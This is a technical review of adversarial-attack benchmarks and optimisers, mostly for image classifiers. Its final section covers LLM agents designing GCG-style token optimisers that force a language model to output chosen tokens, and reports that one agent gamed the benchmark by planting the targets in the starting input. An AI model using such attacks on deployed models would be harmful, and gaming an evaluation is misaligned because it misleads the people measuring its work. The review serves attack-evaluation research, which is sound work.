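Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. They had found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their defences badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without adjustment for each new defence. Croce and Hein fixed the settings of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the logit-ratio loss, with one run for each of nine wrong classes.
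- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the model changes its answer, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, the random search without gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each white-box run takes 100 steps, so an image on which every attack fails requires 1,900 gradient steps, plus 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, including some with random components. The drop of more than 10 percentage points on 13 models, mentioned at the start, came without adjusting any settings for individual models. Because the defences also came from many groups, this is strong evidence for fixed defaults. The test is not completely independent, since Croce and Hein compared losses and versions of PGD on many of the same models.

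Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that a fixed set of attacks may fail on a defence that an expert could break with an attack designed for it. They mention a later extension, Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for a suitable combination of attack, loss and restarts for each defence. AutoAttack also measures accuracy at a single perturbation budget, so it cannot show whether a model that holds up at $8/255$ fails at $9/255$.

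### AttackBench and its optimality score

Unlike AutoAttack, which ranks models, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks. It divides them into two classes. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, keep the perturbation within a given $\epsilon$. Minimum-norm attacks, such as the one by Rony's group, look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err.

To compare the two classes, the benchmark runs each fixed-budget attack at several values of $\epsilon$. Under the maximum norm, it starts at $1/255$, doubles $\epsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has both a success and a failure, it bisects the interval between them. Ten such runs share a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. A minimum-norm attack can use the whole limit for a single run of about 1,000 steps.

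When an attack exceeds the limit, the benchmark returns zero gradients, so the attack cannot progress further. The benchmark also records the best adversarial image found during the run, because some implementations return only the last one.

The score uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the robust accuracy that attack $a$ leaves at budget $\epsilon$, and $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images. The benchmark also constructs an ideal attack, marked $*$, by taking the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. If $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which this ideal attack leaves zero accuracy, the optimality of attack $a$ is

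$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}, \qquad A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

An attack that always matches the best known change scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0. The overall score is the average over several models.

For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1 and 3. Then $\epsilon_0 = 3$, and the area under each curve is the average size of the changes. The ideal attack has an area of 2. An attack whose smallest successful changes have sizes 1.5 and 3 has an area of 2.25, so its optimality is $(3-2.25)/(3-2) = 0.75$.

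The hardest image strongly affects this score. If both attacks need a change of 30 on a third image, $\epsilon_0$ rises to 30 and the same attack scores 0.99, although it is no closer to the ideal on the first two images. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between high scores may therefore hide a considerable difference on typical images. A score of 1 means only that no other tested attack did better.

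### Leading attacks and faulty implementations

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations, from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models. They also ran 35 of them on four ImageNet models. They changed default settings only where needed to fit the pass limit. The table shows the optimality of four leading maximum-norm attacks, based on the best implementation of each.

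| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, several target classes | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| BIM (PGD from the original image) | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| PDPGD (a minimum-norm attack) | 90.8% | 98.2% |

Targeted Auto-PGD led on both datasets, but the other three attacks ranked differently on each. Under the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, untargeted Auto-PGD and DDN, a minimum-norm attack, tied at 92.9%. No attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks finds smaller changes than any single attack.

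Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and every attack that ranked first for any norm changes its step size during the run. Few use Adam or momentum. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for adaptive steps but does not isolate their effect, because the attacks differ in many other ways. BIM, which uses plain sign steps, came within 3 points of the leader on CIFAR-10 and within 1.2 points on ImageNet.

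The implementation sometimes mattered far more than the algorithm. For perturbations measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the ART library's version. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so each value of $\epsilon$ took more passes and the attack reached the pass limit before it could try smaller values. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack wasted passes by differentiating two logits separately, when one backward pass on their difference would have been enough.

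On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% under the maximum norm in the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the logit-ratio loss. This difference may not fully explain the gap, since the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The group also found programming errors that made attacks crash. One attack stopped if any of its starting points failed to fool the model, and two others tried to read past the end of an array.

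Attacks that make the same number of passes can also differ in running time. Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's PGD both made about 2,000 passes per image, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. When run on one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds. The difference probably comes from how the libraries handle batches, since only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own $\epsilon$.

### An experiment with 576 attacks

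The experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues comes closer to isolating individual choices. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts and ran every combination:

- four losses (cross-entropy, the margin loss, the logit-ratio loss, and the correct class's logit alone);
- three saliency maps, which weight the input values before the update (one leaves them unchanged);
- three norms;
- a random start or none;
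- a change of variables, which uses the tanh function to keep pixels in range, or none;
- four optimisers (plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's rule and a version of FAB's rule).

This gives $4\times3\times3\times2\times2\times4 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new. Sheatsley's group tested them on seven datasets, three of images and four of data on phishing, network intrusions and malware. They ranked the attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy curve and a reference curve, which is the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget. This reference is weaker than AttackBench's. If one attack breaks only the first of two images and another breaks only the second, this reference is 50% accuracy, while AttackBench's is zero.

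They then compared pairs of options 1,690 times, each time under one condition, such as a particular dataset or norm. The change of variables did worse in all 86 of its comparisons. This supports the earlier explanation of why Adam did badly in the 2024 test by Xie's group, because that test also used a tanh function.

Adam won practically every comparison it was in. The paper describes 503 significant results as comparisons of Adam with other optimisers, with Adam winning 50%, plain gradient steps 33% and Auto-PGD's rule 16%. However, the total of 1,690 implies 504 comparisons between all pairs of optimisers, so the 503 must also include pairs without Adam. Each of the four optimisers is in half of the pairs, so 50% is about the most that any of them could win. FAB's rule lost practically all of its comparisons, but the group had left out part of it.

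Random starts were better in 51 of 83 significant comparisons, a much weaker result. Among the losses, the correct logit alone won most often, followed by cross-entropy and the margin loss. The logit-ratio loss won none of its significant comparisons, which conflicts with Croce and Hein's results. One reason may be that some datasets, such as phishing, have only two classes, and this loss must be modified to work on them. That cannot explain the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Cross-entropy beat the logit-ratio loss there in 96% of the paired results on an adversarially trained model.

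These counts show how often an option won but not by how much, and many comparisons reuse the same attack runs. The optimiser result also does not directly test Adam in its usual form, because in the maximum-norm attacks Adam receives only the sign of each gradient entry, not its magnitude.

The rankings often did not carry over to other models. On MNIST with a Euclidean limit, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Maximum-norm rankings agreed almost perfectly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, but rankings from CIFAR-10 agreed poorly with those from every other dataset. An attack chosen on one model can therefore be a poor choice for another, particularly if only one of them is adversarially trained.

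### Tuning the fast minimum-norm attack

If the best settings depend on the model, an attacker can search for them automatically. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) does this for the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). At each step, FMN multiplies the limit $\epsilon$ by $1-\gamma$ if the model errs and by $1+\gamma$ if it does not. It then takes a step to lower $J$ and projects the change onto the new limit. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a limit of 0.040 becomes 0.038 after a success or 0.042 after a failure. Since $\gamma$ shrinks during the run, $\epsilon$ settles near the smallest change the attack can find.

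Mura and colleagues considered three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss and the logit-ratio loss. They combined each with gradient descent under a cosine or plateau schedule, or with Adam or its variant AdaMax without a schedule. For each of the 12 combinations, they used Bayesian optimisation to choose the learning rate and other settings over 32 trials. This method fits a statistical model that predicts an attack's result from its settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries the settings with the greatest expected improvement, then refits the model.

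The group tuned the attack separately for each of 12 robust models and tested it on 1,000 images not used for tuning. The table shows the average robust accuracy. The Auto-PGD result uses the better of two losses for each model.

| Models | Untuned FMN | Auto-PGD | FMN, top tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for CIFAR-10 | 68.1% | 65.7% | 65.5% |
| Three for ImageNet | 61.7% | 60.2% | 59.5% |

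Tuning clearly improved FMN but gave it little advantage over Auto-PGD. The combination ranked first in tuning beat Auto-PGD on four CIFAR-10 models, tied on one and did worse on four. It beat Auto-PGD on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Mura and colleagues say their attack beat Auto-PGD on all but two CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses the best of three tuned combinations, chosen after the test.

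The tuning effort was also unequal. With 128 images and 200 steps per trial, tuning all 12 combinations takes about 9.8 million gradient calls per model, or 9,800 for every test image. The group did not tune Auto-PGD and removed its restarts. FMN's main practical advantage is that a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. That run took about 5 seconds on 128 images, compared with 18 to 20 seconds for Auto-PGD with five bisection steps, but tuning one combination took another four minutes.

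Mura and colleagues did not test settings tuned for one model on another, but their results give some indication of what might carry over. Gradient descent with a cosine schedule and the logit-ratio loss was among the top three combinations on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but on only one of the three ImageNet models. Its best learning rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the CIFAR-10 models. Either the models need different step sizes, or the step size hardly matters within this range.

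In an earlier version by Floris, Mura and colleagues, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, the loss appears to matter far more than the optimiser or schedule, but the cross-entropy runs probably had a fault. Averaged over nine CIFAR-10 models, the margin loss left 64% to 68% accuracy, whichever optimiser and schedule were used, while cross-entropy left 83% to 96%. Several cross-entropy runs left one model at 100%, whereas Auto-PGD with the same loss later left 74.1% on what appears to be the same model. FMN originally used its loss to estimate the distance to the nearest error, which works for the margin loss but not for cross-entropy. The 2024 version dropped this estimate.

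The results with the margin loss give no sign that warm restarts help. A cosine schedule with warm restarts left 67% accuracy with Adam and 68% with gradient descent, compared with 66% and 67% for a single cosine decay. These figures appear to come from the tuning set of at most 100 images, so a one-point difference is not reliable.

### Searching for an update formula

*Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for new update rules, whereas hyperparameter tuning chooses among known ones. The method builds a formula by applying operations such as addition, division, sign and logarithm to the gradient, running averages and constants. Every formula corresponds to a path through a tree in which each branch adds an operation.

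At each level, the search completes the branches at random, tests the resulting formulas and follows the branch with the best average score. It runs 32 tests at each of four levels, for 128 in total. To save computation, it first feeds each formula random vectors in place of gradients and rejects the formula if its output does not point in roughly the same direction as those vectors. It also skips formulas that are mathematically equivalent to one it has already tested.

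For attacks, the search replaced the sign function in PGD. Many of the best formulas used a logarithm instead. A logarithm can retain some information about magnitude without letting the largest gradients dominate. As an illustration, not the rule that the search found, take

$$\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{|g|}{0.01}\right).$$

Gradients of 0.01 and 1 give updates of 0.69 and 4.62. The second update is 6.7 times the first, whereas it would be 100 times the first with raw gradients and equal to it with the sign rule.

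Wang and colleagues searched for a rule using one robust CIFAR-10 network from Carmon and colleagues, then tested the chosen rule on eight others. Each attack ran once for 100 steps with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The table gives the rule's gain in attack success as a share of all test images.

| Model | Gain over PGD | Gain over Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in the search | 0.52 points | 0.13 points |
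| Eight others, median | 0.50 points | 0.06 points |
| Eight others, range | 0.37 to 0.90 points | 0 to 0.11 points |

The gain over PGD therefore carried over almost completely to models not used in the search. But all nine were robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, so the test does not cover other datasets or models that mask their gradients. The gain over Auto-PGD is negligible, at most 13 images in 10,000. More interestingly, a simple formula matched Auto-PGD without using Auto-PGD's hand-designed checkpoints. The search also tuned a learning rate for each formula, in runs not counted among the 128 tests, so part of the gain over PGD may come from a better step size.

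### Optimisers written by language models

*Claudini* (2026) used language-model agents to design token optimisers. In these agents, a language model writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to try next. The agents started with 33 existing methods and their results. Each optimiser had to find 15 input tokens that make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the loss mainly reflects how well the optimiser searches.

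The baseline was Bayesian tuning of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials each. Every evaluated attack had a limit of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. The table gives the average loss on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B for the development targets and for new ones.

| Optimiser | Development targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
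| Designed by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Designed by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Same method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

These losses appear to be averages per token, since some failed designs scored about 12, close to the loss from guessing at random among 150,000 tokens. If so, a loss of 0.26 means that each target token typically had a probability of 77%, and a loss of 2.45 means 9%. Two agents did much better than Bayesian tuning, while GLM-5.1 did worse. The difference between Claude and Kimi on new targets is much smaller than the variation between targets.

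Much of the agents' advantage came from existing methods. Claude's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 when it started with the full set of methods, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG. The agents could also combine methods, whereas Bayesian tuning could only adjust each method's settings. The comparison therefore reflects the larger search space as well as any advantage of language models as designers.

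A benchmark of optimisers has to control the starting input as well as compute. Under equal compute, GPT-5.5 reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04 by placing the target tokens in the starting input, without improving the search. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison.

Claude's best design also had the lowest average loss and the best median rank across five language models when all methods were tested on new targets. Claude had used three of these models during development, while the Bayesian search had tuned its methods on only one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B. This is encouraging evidence that the gain extends beyond one model, but the comparison favours Claude and only partly tests performance on unseen models.
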